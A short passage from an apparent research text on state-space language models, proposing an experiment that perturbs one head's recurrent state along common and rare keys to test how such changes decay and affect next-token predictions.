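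Most other intervention studies do not test the state itself, which is the memory that a layer carries forward. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, replaces other activations in Mamba and finds that groups of them affect the output.

One could test the delta-rule prediction in a large model by making two equally strong changes to the state of one head, one along keys that later tokens use often and one along keys they rarely use. If the text is held fixed, the recorded gates and keys determine exactly how both changes decay. One would then measure how each change affects the next-token scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and repeat the comparison while the model generates its own text. The results would show how much of a perturbation's effect comes from the state where it started, from the layers above and from the new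 tokens.
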